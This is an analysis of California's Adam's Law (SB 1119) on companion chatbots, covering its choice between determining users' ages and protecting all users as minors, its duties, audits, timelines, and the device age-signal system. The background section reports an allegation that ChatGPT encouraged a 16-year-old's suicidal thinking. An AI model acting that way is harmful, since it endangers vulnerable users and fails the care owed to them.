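# Adam's Law: determining every chatbot user's age or protecting all users as minors

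## Adam's Law and the choice it gives chatbot operators

Adam's Law is a California statute on the safety of children who talk to companion chatbots. These are AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can maintain something like a relationship with the user. The law began as Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 as Chapter 190 of that year's statutes. It applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California, and it counts everyone under 18 as a child. An operator must either determine each user's age or give every user, adults included, the law's main protections for children.

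Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. He first used ChatGPT for geometry and chemistry homework, and within months was asking it why he felt lonely and had no happiness, according to a news account in *Companion chatbots* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. His family is suing OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, and alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thinking. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office on the bill's passage, quotes his parents calling the bill "a serious and much needed step forward".

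Padilla wrote the bill with Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. The Assembly passed it 64 to 4 on 31 August 2026, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 39 to 0 the same day. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended, mostly over audits, liability and vague terms.

### What counts as a companion chatbot

SB 1119 uses the definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, an earlier Padilla bill whose text is in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Under that definition, a companion chatbot is an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition gives human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions as examples of how a system might meet those needs. The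 test is what the system can do, regardless of how its maker markets it or why someone uses it.

The definition of a companion chatbot plainly covers Replika, an app that offers a customizable virtual friend or partner, and plainly excludes an airline's bot that only rebooks flights and traces lost bags. ChatGPT is the most important case, and Assembly committee staff described it in two different ways within about two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026), from June, distinguishes companion bots from "general-purpose models like ChatGPT or Gemini". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), from July, includes both products in the category because many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. TechNet, a technology trade association, read the definition the same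 way and objected that a 17-year-old using a productivity assistant for school work would come under rules written for virtual companions.

The broader reading seems better because it fits the word "capable" and the legislature named the law after a boy who used ChatGPT. But staff analyses do not bind a court, so the question remains unsettled for any general assistant whose maker has removed memory and personality.

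The law leaves out three kinds of product and two kinds of provider:

- bots that serve only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants in a speaker, if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses in the user;
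- colleges and universities that offer a chatbot exclusively for educational settings;
- employers and other entities, when they offer a chatbot exclusively to their personnel for workplace use.

The product exclusions are narrower than they look. A general assistant that helps with spreadsheets is not "used only" for productivity if it will also discuss a user's breakup, and a game character that asks about the player's day is no longer excluded.

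### SB 243 and the reward for not asking

Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. Before that, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), California had no law specifically on companion chatbots. Some of SB 243's duties cover all users. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and must keep a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and referring users to crisis services.

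Three further duties applied only to a user whom the operator "knows is a minor". The operator had to tell that user that the chatbot was AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

SB 243 gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages, because its three duties to minors apply only when a company knows a user is a minor. Suppose two companies run identical chatbots with identical audiences, and a fifth of each audience is under 18. The first company asks for a birth date at sign-up, so it knows about its minors, owes each of them the three duties, and faces suits from injured users for at least $1,000 per violation. The second company doesn't ask, knows of no minors, and owes them nothing extra. It still runs some risk, because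 SB 243 does not define "knows" and a plaintiff could point to a user who had typed that she was in ninth grade.

Padilla first tried to strengthen SB 243 with a separate bill, SB 300, which would have left this problem roughly where it was. The Assembly privacy committee covered that bill in a second analysis, also called *Companion chatbots* (2026). The American Academy of Pediatrics, California supported SB 300 because it believed the bill created a "constructive knowledge" standard, under which an operator is responsible for what it should have known from the circumstances. Committee staff described the bill's threshold as actual knowledge, which is a much weaker standard. The question became moot on 30 August 2026, when the Assembly moved SB 300 to its inactive file, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

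SB 1119 passed the next day. It repeals the three duties to known minors and instead requires operators to treat every user as a minor unless they determine which users are minors.

### The veto and the ballot measure

Two other proposals shaped the bill. AB 1064, by Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. The Senate narrowed it considerably in September 2025, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025). Newsom still vetoed it, on the day he signed SB 243. He objected that its restrictions on conversational AI tools were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of them, when adolescents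 need to learn how to use AI safely. He promised to work with the legislature on a replacement the following year.

Early in 2026 OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, to propose a ballot measure covering age assurance, risk assessments, content, privacy and audits. Child safety and civil society groups criticized the measure's contents and objected to a company drafting its own regulation. Children Now, one of the critics, found "numerous loopholes" in it. Business groups also preferred to leave the matter to the legislature, where, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table". OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the ballot effort. SB 1119 adopted much of the measure's framework, and Common Sense Media eventually supported the bill.

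Newsom's veto helps explain the form of SB 1119. He had rejected a law that might push children off chatbots altogether. The replacement lets children keep using chatbots with protections, which requires a way to decide who gets those protections.

### The two routes

GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the signed text. The choice is in section 21811 of the Business and Professions Code.

On the *age-determination route*, the operator determines each user's age. It first checks the age signal, an age range that a device's operating system or app store sends to an app under a separate statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act. If the signal does not settle the user's age, the operator applies the standard in California's social media law for concluding that a user is not a minor. The Attorney General's rules on that standard were still in draft in late November 2026. Users found to be children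 get the child protections, and adults get the ordinary product. An operator may also turn children away, which exempts it from most of the law's other duties.

On the *all-users route*, the operator gives everyone the child protections instead of determining each user's age. These protections include crisis response, barred outputs, parental controls, and limits on advertising and data use. They also include *default limits*: no memory between conversations, no push notifications, and a maximum of one hour per session and two hours per day.

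A 40-year-old who talks to a companion app every evening can keep using it as before once the operator has checked her age. If the operator instead protects all users as minors, the app doesn't ask her age, but it also doesn't retain yesterday's conversation and stops after an hour. The operator may lift these default limits only if it has "actual knowledge" that she is not a child, so any adult who wants the full product still needs an age check.

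### How the alternative entered the bill

Padilla introduced the bill on 17 February 2026 and amended it on 25 March. The version that reached the first committee gave operators one option, to verify users' ages through the Digital Age Assurance Act. Staff of the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee proposed the second option for the hearing on 20 April. They suggested letting an operator "instead apply the appropriate settings of the bill for children to all users". Their only stated reason was that this would provide an alternative to age verification.

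The suggestion fits awkwardly with another in the same analysis. The business coalition had complained that a children's safety bill should not create obligations toward adults without making that clear, and staff responded by proposing to limit the bill's provisions to "child users". The all-users route would extend those provisions to adults again, but only if the operator chooses it.

One day later, the Senate Judiciary Committee was already describing two options, and it remarked that the bill "does not require an operator to guess" whether its users are children. The amended text of 28 April contained both options, and the Assembly Committee on Judiciary summarized them in June in nearly the same words.

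Later documents are less clear. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, on the version of 25 June, mentions only the device signal. The analysis probably left out the alternative for brevity, though the authors may have dropped it from the bill for a time. The press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla also mentions only the signal, although the bill it describes had passed with both routes in it.

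None of these analyses mentions the final text's fallback to the social media law or its actual-knowledge condition for lifting an adult's default limits. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists further amendments on 17 and 28 August, after the last policy committee had finished with the bill, and both provisions were probably added then. If so, no policy committee examined the rules for how an operator handles a user without a signal or an adult who wants the limits lifted.

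The limits also changed. The April version of the bill would have stopped push notifications only from midnight to 6 a.m. and during school hours on weekdays, and it would have required operators to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. The enacted version turns notifications off entirely and replaces the 48-hour deletion rule with one that switches off memory. If an operator chose to protect all users as minors, each of these edits would also change the product adults got.

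### The vocabulary of age checks

*Age assurance* is the general term for establishing a person's age or age range by any method. Four families of method come up throughout the subject:

- *Declaration* relies on what the user or a parent states, such as a typed birth date.
- *Estimation* derives a probable age from a physical trait, most often a face in a selfie.
- *Inference* draws a conclusion from behavior or records, such as the age of an account or the topics a user raises.
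- *Verification* compares the user with an authoritative source, such as a driver's license.

The committee analyses use "verify" loosely. The device signal they refer to passes along an age range that a parent can set on the device, which is closer to declaration than to verification.

An age check can mistake a child for an adult (a *missed minor*) or an adult for a child (a *misjudged adult*). Making a given check stricter usually reduces missed minors but increases misjudged adults. If an operator instead protects all users as minors, children get the protections without anyone having to identify them, but every adult starts out with a child's settings.

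### Timetable

California statutes normally take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, and SB 1119 sets a later date only for some of its sections. It sets no date for the choice in section 21811, which therefore appears to bind operators from 1 January 2027, six months before the child protections become operative. SB 243's three duties to known minors seem to lapse the same day, so neither the old duties nor the new ones would apply in the first half of 2027.

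The audit section has two versions with the same audit dates. Which version applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The choice between the two routes; age signals from devices |
| 1 July 2027 | Child protections, risk assessments and published safety policies; SB 243's annual reports to the state Office of Suicide Prevention |
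| 1 January 2028 | The Attorney General's public complaint system; operators' first tests of their safety features with children and parents |
| 1 January 2029 | First independent child safety audit, or before public release for a chatbot that launches later; then one every two years |
| 1 January 2032 | End of the audit exemption for operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year |

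## Which duties follow from each route

An operator's choice under section 21811 affects how it treats its users and, together with the law's definition of "operator", determines whether it must assess risks to children, publish a safety policy and pay for independent audits. The legislature was still rewriting both the section and the definition three days before the final vote, which may explain why they fit together badly in places.

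### The wording of the choice

Section 21811 requires an operator to do "either of the following". Subdivision (a) is the age-determination route. The operator must first try to determine "the age of a user" under the Digital Age Assurance Act, the statute that creates the age signal. If it can't, it must rely on a determination under one subparagraph of the social media law. That subparagraph covers only whether the operator has reasonably determined that the user is not a minor, so it can be used to identify an adult but not to establish that someone is 15. Section 21811 doesn't specify how to treat a user who isn't found to be an adult at this step, though the natural answer is to treat that user as a child.

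Under subdivision (b), the all-users route, the operator gives everyone the protections that children receive under sections 21812(d) and 21813. The default limits on memory, notifications and time stay in place for each user "unless the operator has actual knowledge the user is not a child".

The two routes therefore set different standards of proof for adults. An adult using a chatbot in a web browser, with no age signal, might meet the "reasonable determination" standard through a facial age estimate and get the full adult product under subdivision (a). It is less clear that the same estimate would give an operator the "actual knowledge" it needs to turn on the chatbot's memory for her under subdivision (b), because the law doesn't define that term.

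CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news organization that tracks California bills, reproduces the successive versions of the text with the edits marked. An amendment on 28 August 2026 replaced "verify" with "determine" in subdivision (a), a weaker verb that suits a law relying mainly on the age signal. The marked text also shows that the June version already included the option to protect all users as minors. The committee analysis of 1 July omitted this option and mentioned only the age signal.

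The legislature did not make age assurance mandatory, although the press release on the bill's passage from Senator Steve Padilla's office lists "Mandatory age assurance" as the bill's first requirement. A company with a web-based chatbot could protect everyone as a minor and never ask anyone's age. The phrase is closer to the truth for apps, because the Digital Age Assurance Act separately requires an app's developer to request the age signal. Even so, an app's operator may choose subdivision (b), and a court would give the section's wording far more weight than a press release.

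Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law*, a commentary for the law firm ZwillGen, that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections to everyone. They contrast this with chatbot laws in many other states, where an operator owes a minor special protection only if it knew or should have known the user's age.

The law sets no procedure for choosing a route, so an operator doesn't have to file a notice or tell the Attorney General which one it has taken. Until operators must start publishing their policies in July 2027, a regulator who finds a chatbot without age checks may be unable to tell whether the company has chosen to protect all users as minors or has done nothing.

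### Three outcomes

Section 21810.5(j) defines "operator" broadly as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. For most of the law, it narrows the term to those who admit children "once age has been determined" under section 21811. The broad definition still applies to the choice between determining every user's age and protecting all users as minors, the duty in section 21812(b) to publish a description of age checks, and enforcement under section 21816.

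As a result, an operator that determines ages and turns children away has very few other duties under Adam's Law. Eichen and Leong read the definition the same way.

| Provision | Ages determined, minors excluded | Ages determined, minors admitted | Everyone protected as a minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21812(a): risk assessment and mitigation | No | Yes | Unclear |
| 21812(b): public description of age checks | Yes | No | No |
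| 21812(c): public child safety policy | No | Yes | Unclear |
| 21812(d): crisis response, default limits, barred outputs, parental controls | No | Yes, for child users | Yes, for all users |
| 21812.5: notice to a parent and preserved records after serious self-harm | No | Yes | Unclear |
| 21813: limits on advertising and data use | No | Yes, for child users | Yes, for all users |
| 21814: independent audits | No | Yes | Unclear |

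SB 243's remaining duties, such as the suicide and self-harm protocol, apply in all three cases.

An operator can't qualify for the first column just by labeling its product "adults only". It has to determine users' ages. Eichen and Leong report that the Attorney General's proposed rules reject self-declared ages and age limits in terms of service as methods.

### Risk assessments, published policies and audits

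From 1 July 2027, an operator that determines ages and admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance, so a new underlying model would normally count and a new color scheme would not. According to the signed text on GovBuddy, the assessment covers four kinds of harm from a child's use of the chatbot:

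- physical injury or financial loss that the operator could reasonably foresee;
- foreseeable emotional or psychological harm, if it would be severe for "a reasonable child";
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The operator summarizes the results of its evaluations for each kind of harm. It cites the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and describes any evaluations that don't rely on public benchmarks. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that decision. It then has to take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it found. One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and an operator can reuse an assessment it made under a similar law.

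Earlier versions of the bill required a new assessment every year. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called that overly prescriptive, and the authors dropped the annual requirement on 17 August. GovBuddy's summary of the law still describes the assessment as annual, but the statutory text below the summary is authoritative. On 28 August the authors removed the deadline of 1 July 2027 for the first assessment. A chatbot already on the market on 1 July 2027 therefore seems to need no assessment until its next substantial modification, though few commercial chatbots go long without one.

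The public child safety policy describes at a high level how the chatbot prevents and responds to these harms, how the operator identifies likely children, and how the operator carries out the child protections. An operator that excludes children publishes only a description of its age checks.

AB 1405, a bill that regulates AI auditors, determines which of the two versions of section 21814 applies. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as chaptered on 9 September, the day before Newsom signed Adam's Law. Under the ordinary rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which would bring the second version of section 21814 into operation. That version omits both the detailed rules on auditor independence and the lead auditor's certification under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 has its own independence rules.

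Starting 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from conducting "covered AI audits", but the state has until that same day to set up the registry. The first audits under Adam's Law are also due by then, so large operators with existing chatbots will probably have to hire auditors in 2028, before registration exists. The main safeguard for those audits would be the requirement in Adam's Law to use an "independent third-party auditor".

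An auditor reports on whether the operator has established and followed policies for complying with the law, and describes any material deviations from the law's requirements. The operator sends a summary to the Attorney General within 30 business days and posts a shorter one online within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause". If the operator's own risk assessment shows that a substantial modification increases the risk to children, the operator needs an extra audit before releasing it. This gives the operator an incentive to find that the risk has not increased.

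### Whether an all-users operator owes assessments and audits

Courts will probably have to settle the entries marked "unclear" in the table. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adopt regulations for the whole chapter, but a 28 August amendment deleted that power. The Attorney General's pending rules on age checks fall under the social media law and can't easily be used to resolve questions about audits.

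A web-based companion service that gives everyone a child's settings and never asks about age almost certainly has child users. But because it has determined nobody's age, it is hard to describe it as an operator that allows child users "once age has been determined".

Taken literally, the definition exempts this company from most of the law. Subdivision (b) would still require it to give everyone the child protections, but it would not need a risk assessment, safety policy or audit, and it would have no duty under section 21812.5 to notify a parent after learning of a child's serious self-harm. The wording of subdivision (b) offers some support for this reading, because the legislature named only sections 21812(d) and 21813 when it could have written "this chapter". The result also isn't absurd, since a company that gives up its ordinary adult product might reasonably have fewer other duties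 in return.

But another plausible purpose of the phrase "once age has been determined" is to protect companies that turn children away. No age check is perfect, so each of these companies will miss some minors. Without the phrase, one missed minor might make the company an operator that "allows child users" and subject it to every duty in the law. If the phrase exists to prevent that, it does not affect a company that knowingly admits children and protects everyone.

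The rest of section 21812 fits this explanation better. Subdivisions (b) and (c) divide operators into those that prohibit child users and those that permit them, with no third group. An operator's safety policy must describe, "if applicable", how the operator identifies likely children, which allows for operators that don't try to identify them.

The literal reading would also weaken enforcement by families. The law lets a harmed child sue over violations of the main duties in section 21812(d). If an all-users operator is not an "operator" under that section, its failure to protect a child arguably violates only section 21811, for which the law provides no private suit. A company could then avoid such suits by not learning its users' ages. SB 243 created much the same incentive, and the legislature probably did not mean to recreate it.

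Eichen and Leong summarize the law as requiring risk assessments and audits of platforms "that allow children as users", which would include an operator that protects all users as minors. Their reading seems better, although a company that followed the literal definition would have a respectable defense.

The dispute matters less for apps. As Eichen and Leong note, the Digital Age Assurance Act treats a developer that receives an age signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. An app operator that protects all users as minors will therefore still learn many users' age ranges, and would struggle to argue that it has determined no ages. The literal reading mainly helps companies that offer their chatbots only through a browser.

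For those companies, the risk assessment is more urgent than the audits. The first audits aren't due until 1 January 2029, and smaller operators are exempt from them until 2032. A cautious operator that protects all users as minors would do the assessment first and leave the argument about audits for later.

### What applies from January to June 2027

Section 21811 and the repeal of SB 243's duties to known minors have no delayed start, so both take effect months before the child protections begin on 1 July 2027.

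An operator that chooses to determine ages must therefore start identifying children in January, although Adam's Law doesn't require it to protect them until July. For an all-users operator the text is stranger, because it must apply protections that are not yet in operation. There are three ways to read this:

- *There is nothing to apply until July.* Subdivision (b) covers protections "afforded to children", and sections that are not yet operative afford children none.
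- *The protections bind all-users operators from January.* On this view, subdivision (b) copies the content of the later sections into section 21811 and so makes it binding at once.
- *The choice itself starts in July.* The bill's official digest uses the phrase "beginning July 1, 2027" for the new duties on operators.

The first reading is the most convincing. If the protections applied from January, companies that protect everyone would face the full rules six months before companies that determine ages, for no apparent reason. Starting the choice in July would be sensible policy, but the digest is only a summary, and it gives its date for risk assessments and related duties. Eichen and Leong also state that the law takes effect on 1 January and that most obligations follow in July.

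Children keep some protection in the meantime. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 243 requires operators to warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and it lets injured users sue. Those provisions remain, along with the rule on disclosing that a chatbot is artificial and the suicide and self-harm protocol. But known minors lose break reminders and specific protection against sexually explicit content.

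The gap seems accidental. TechNet, the technology trade association, had complained that SB 243 and SB 1119 would impose different rules for the same notices to minors, one requiring them every three hours and the other "periodically". Committee staff suggested that Padilla align the two laws. The amendments of 17 August removed the overlap by deleting SB 243's duties, but they did not delay the deletion until the new duties began.

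SB 300, Padilla's other chatbot bill, would have prevented the gap, but it stalled on 30 August. The version on GovBuddy keeps the three duties, in a stricter form, for users an operator actually knows to be minors. The legislature could still act in early 2027 through an urgency statute, which takes effect immediately.

Penalties under Adam's Law depend on the number of affected children, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that a missing age check affected a child who was not yet entitled to any protections. Most operators therefore face little financial risk from the choice before July, though they are safer with age checks in place by January. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order a company to comply.

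### What a known adult can unlock

If an operator that protects all users as minors learns from an age signal that a user is an adult, it may restore her chatbot's memory and lift her time limits. It is less clear whether the chatbot may also express romantic interest in her, which is one of the outputs the law bars for children.

Subdivision (b) suggests that an operator that protects all users as minors may not lift the ban on certain outputs for known adults. The operator must give the child protections to "all users", and the exception for known adults covers only the default limits in section 21812(d)(3). The barred outputs are in paragraph (5), so they fall outside the exception, as do the crisis response protocol, notices that the chatbot is artificial, and limits on advertising.

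The history of the exception supports the same conclusion. Under paragraph (3), only a parent can change the default limits, and nobody can change them if the account has no linked parent account. The June version extended those rules to everyone, so a 40-year-old would have had a one-hour session limit with no way to remove it. The exception, which CalMatters' comparison shows was added on 17 August, addresses the default limits but not the barred outputs.

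An operator could answer that paragraph (5) bars outputs only "with respect to a child user", and that preventing an adult from having a romantic conversation does not protect children. It could add that Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, asked the legislature to apply the bill to all users, and the legislature did not require that. These are good arguments about the law's purpose, but they conflict with the words "all users", which the legislature chose for this route. The operator's best argument is that it has now determined this user's age and may treat her under subdivision (a) instead, but this works only if an operator can use both routes at once.

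The exception also creates a problem for parents. Read literally, it forbids any change to the default limits unless the operator knows that the user is an adult. A father could give his 16-year-old a third hour a day on a service that determines ages, but not on one that protects all users as minors. Yet subdivision (b) also incorporates the rule that parental controls must let a parent adjust each of these limits.

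The two provisions are compatible if the exception restricts only changes made without a parent. The phrase "parental default settings" in the same sentence supports this reading, and there is no apparent policy reason to overrule parents. An operator that lets a linked parent adjust the limits probably complies with both provisions.

### Checking some users and protecting the rest

Many operators would like to combine the routes. An operator might have an app and website with 1,000 users, of whom age signals identify 700 as adults and 150 as minors. The other 150 use a browser that sends no signal.

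| Approach | 700 known adults | 150 known minors | 150 users without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determine every age | Ordinary product | Child protections | Further age check |
| Protect everyone | Child protections, with default limits removable | Child protections | Child protections |
| Combine the routes | Ordinary product | Child protections | Child protections, with an optional age check |

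The combined approach spares 150 people a further age check and leaves 700 adults with the product they had. The objection is that Adam's Law requires an operator to do "either" of two things, and this operator has neither determined every user's age nor given all users the child protections. Eichen and Leong's description of the duty as determining "every user's age" is consistent with that objection, as is the Assembly Judiciary Committee's June summary, published by the California Legislature, which refers to verifying "the age of users" in the plural.

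The statute, however, refers to "the age of a user", which allows an operator to proceed one person at a time. The social media law's standard also supports this approach. It depends on whether the operator has reasonably determined that someone is not a minor, so a user who never takes the further check is in the same position as one who fails it. An operator that combines the routes can therefore say that it is following subdivision (a) and treating everyone it can't clear as a child.

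This is probably lawful and seems unlikely to harm anyone, because every user the operator had not determined to be an adult would get a child's protections. A child could still receive the adult product because of a mistaken signal or check, but the same risk exists under subdivision (a). A strict prosecutor might object that the operator never tried to determine the ages of the last 150 people. Offering each of them an age check, as in the table, would weaken that objection.

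An operator that combines the two routes would lose its best argument for avoiding risk assessments and audits, because it admits children and has determined users' ages.

A company with several chatbots might want to choose a route for each one, for example by checking ages and excluding children from a romance app while protecting everyone on a homework assistant. Section 21811 doesn't mention individual products, but sections 21812(b) and (c) depend on whether the operator admits children to "a companion chatbot", which suggests that an operator can choose differently for each product. The two-hour daily limit, however, covers all of an operator's companion chatbots together, so a company that admits children to two products has to add up each child's time across both.

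## Using the age signal sent by phones and computers

An operator with an app has to request the age signal whichever route it takes, because a separate statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires it. The Act makes operating system companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft ask for an age when someone sets up a phone or computer, and pass an age range on to apps. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote it as AB 1043, which Newsom signed in October 2025. Her follow-up bill, AB 1856, rewrote much of it and became law on 10 September 2026, the same day as Adam's Law. As of 24 November, the Act was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group.

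### From device setup to the app

The amended text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces, works in four steps:

1. *Setup.* The account holder enters the birth date or age of the device's primary user. The Act defines an account holder as an adult, or as the parent or guardian of a user under 18.
2. *Conversion.* The operating system turns that entry into one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. It may send only the minimum information the Act requires, so the app doesn't learn the birth date.
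3. *Request.* When someone downloads an app and launches it on a device, the app's developer must request the signal from the operating system or the app store.
4. *Knowledge.* Once the developer receives the signal, the law treats it as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal.

The fourth step matters most for liability. Several child protection laws apply only when a company actually knows that a user is a child, and companies have long argued that they can't be sure of anyone's age. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final Assembly analysis of AB 1043, lists removing that argument as one of the bill's main benefits.

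The Legislature took the four ranges from the state's consumer privacy act, which requires a parent's consent to sell a child's data if the child is under 13 and the child's own consent if the child is 13 to 15. The ranges happen to fit Adam's Law fairly well.

| Signal | Consequence for a companion chatbot |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | Child protections; federal parental consent rules; a parent can switch off access |
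| 13 to 15 | Child protections; a parent can switch off access |
| 16 to 17 | Child protections, but the chatbot may store old conversations for the user to resume if it builds no lasting profile from them |
| 18 and over | Ordinary product, or removable default limits if the operator protects all users as minors |

The original Act defined a "user" as a child, which made it unclear how the system applied to adults, even though one of its age ranges covered them. AB 1856 deleted that definition. This matters for Adam's Law because an operator that determines ages mostly needs the signal to identify adults.

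Under the Act, a developer that learns a user's age range through its app is treated as knowing it across "any platform of an application", including a website where the user can create an account for the same service. Suppose a phone reports that its user is 13 to 15, and she later logs in to the same chatbot account on a laptop. The rule appears to cover the laptop too, because only a separate clause, on logins from the phone itself, mentions the device.

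The developer does not have to request a new signal at every login, but it may request one periodically. An operator has a practical reason to ask again, because otherwise it will keep treating a user as a child after she turns 18.

### Information that contradicts the signal

A developer must treat the signal as the primary indicator of a user's age unless it has "clear and convincing" internal information that the user's age is different. In that case, the developer must rely on the internal information, and the law treats the developer as knowing the age range it indicates. In California courts, "clear and convincing" normally means that a fact is highly probable.

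The rule came out of a dispute with streaming services. When Newsom signed AB 1043, he asked the Legislature to deal with family accounts that several people use on several devices. The Motion Picture Association wanted streaming services to be able to rely on their own records, and it pointed out that the Act didn't settle which age a developer "knew" when its records and the signal disagreed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) describes the solution, which applies to every developer. The age a parent gives when setting up a child's profile within a family account overrides the signal.

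A chatbot company's records are different because its users talk about themselves. A user whose phone reports that they are an adult may mention tenth grade, a learner's permit or an upcoming sixteenth birthday. The Act lists only ages that someone shares about the user of an account or profile, but other evidence may also count. One remark probably doesn't meet the standard, because adults write fiction and ask questions for their children. An explicit statement of age that fits weeks of talk about school comes much closer.

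The Act forbids developers to "willfully disregard" information they have, but it doesn't require them to search conversations for such clues. An operator that already runs a system to flag likely minors would find it hard to ignore the flags, while one with no such system has less information to disregard. This restores a little of the old incentive to avoid learning users' ages.

Information that contradicts the age signal can also help an adult. A 22-year-old may still use a tablet that her father set up with the wrong birth year when she was 14. If the operator has already established her age reliably, it should use that result. But the Act forbids companies to "prompt the user to change the user's age information", so an operator shouldn't greet her with a message suggesting she edit the device's settings. Explaining the settings after she complains seems safer, although the Act doesn't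 cover that case.

### Devices and apps that send no signal

Many devices will send no age signal at first. For a device set up before 2027, the operating system provider has until 1 July 2027 to offer a screen for entering an age. The system must *require* an entry when a new device is set up, but it only has to *allow* one on an older device, so the owner of a phone set up in 2024 can ignore the screen indefinitely.

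Older apps follow the same timetable. If someone downloaded an app before 2027 and the developer has updated it since the start of 2026, the developer must request a signal by 1 July 2027. The rule doesn't cover apps last updated in 2025, but a commercial chatbot would rarely go that long without an update. Adam's Law appears to require operators, from January, either to determine every user's age or to protect all users as minors. An operator that determines ages may therefore need another method for many existing users until July.

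Some software falls outside the system permanently:

- *Open-source operating systems.* The Act exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under terms that let people copy, change and redistribute it. A user of Debian, a free version of Linux, may therefore send no signal.
- *Operating systems without account setup.* The duty to ask for an age applies only if the system has that feature.
- *Extensions and plug-ins.* A store that offers only add-ons for another program is not a covered app store, so a chatbot that runs solely as a browser extension seems to receive nothing.

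It is unclear how far the open-source exemption extends. EFF asked in May 2026 how it would apply when a company builds open-source software into a commercial product. Android, for example, has an open-source core, but most Android phones also include Google's proprietary services. Google probably can't use the exemption for those phones, since its licenses don't let people freely redistribute the whole package. The exemption also mentions applications, but it appears only in the definition of an operating system provider, so the developer of an open-source chatbot app still seems to have a developer's duties.

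The Act does not hold a developer liable for an erroneous age signal if the developer made a good-faith effort to comply, taking into account available technology and outages. Operating system providers and app stores get similar protection. Otherwise, the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

### What Apple and Google offer

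Apple's developer interface is called Declared Age Range, and Google's is Play Age Signals. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Countdown to Jan. 1, 2026*, a law firm's guide from late 2025, described Google's as a beta with open questions about implementation. The companies developed these tools largely for other laws, including one in Texas that goes much further than California's. The Texas law requires age assurance for new Apple accounts and a parent's consent for every app a minor downloads, according to iClarified, an Apple news site.

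Apple's tool lets a parent set the age range that apps receive for a child, according to Biometric Update's *Apple updates Declared Age Range API for national, state-level age assurance laws*. The tool can also send the app a label showing how Apple established the age, such as "selfDeclared". In March 2026, a developer asked on Apple's forum page *Declared Age Range* (2026) whether apps in Brazil should accept every label except "selfDeclared".

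A California operator doesn't have the same freedom to reject a self-declared age, because the Act makes the signal the primary indicator of age whether or not anyone checked it. The app may not even be allowed to ask for the label, because the Act forbids a developer from requesting more than the minimum information it needs to comply, and the four age ranges are enough for that.

Apple's system for Texas would also leave gaps in California. In *Declared Age Range API*, a developer posting as oleksiikaharov reported that the tool returned a "not available" error on Macs. An Apple engineer replied that the Texas obligations covered only iPhone and iPad apps, whereas California's Act also covers computers. The same developer described a menu of apps that the user had allowed to receive an age range, but California's Act requires the operating system to answer a developer's request, with no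 exception for users who would prefer not to share.

Older phones are also a problem because versions of iOS before iOS 26 lack the tool. In *Declared Age Range*, skitudeiosdevelopers asked Apple what to do about these versions, and an Apple engineer said to build the app with the newer development kit. That doesn't add the tool to an older phone, so an operator that receives no age signal from one has to fall back on the social media law's standard or protect the user as a minor.

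### Why an app that protects everyone still learns ages

A company that treats every user as a minor to avoid knowing who its users are must still request the age signal in its app, because nothing in Adam's Law suspends that duty. If it never does, it breaks the Digital Age Assurance Act and risks penalties for each affected child.

By contrast, a company that offers its chatbot only on a website and protects every user as a minor may be forbidden to request an age signal. Nobody may request one unless the Act or another law requires it, and such a company has no evident duty to do so.

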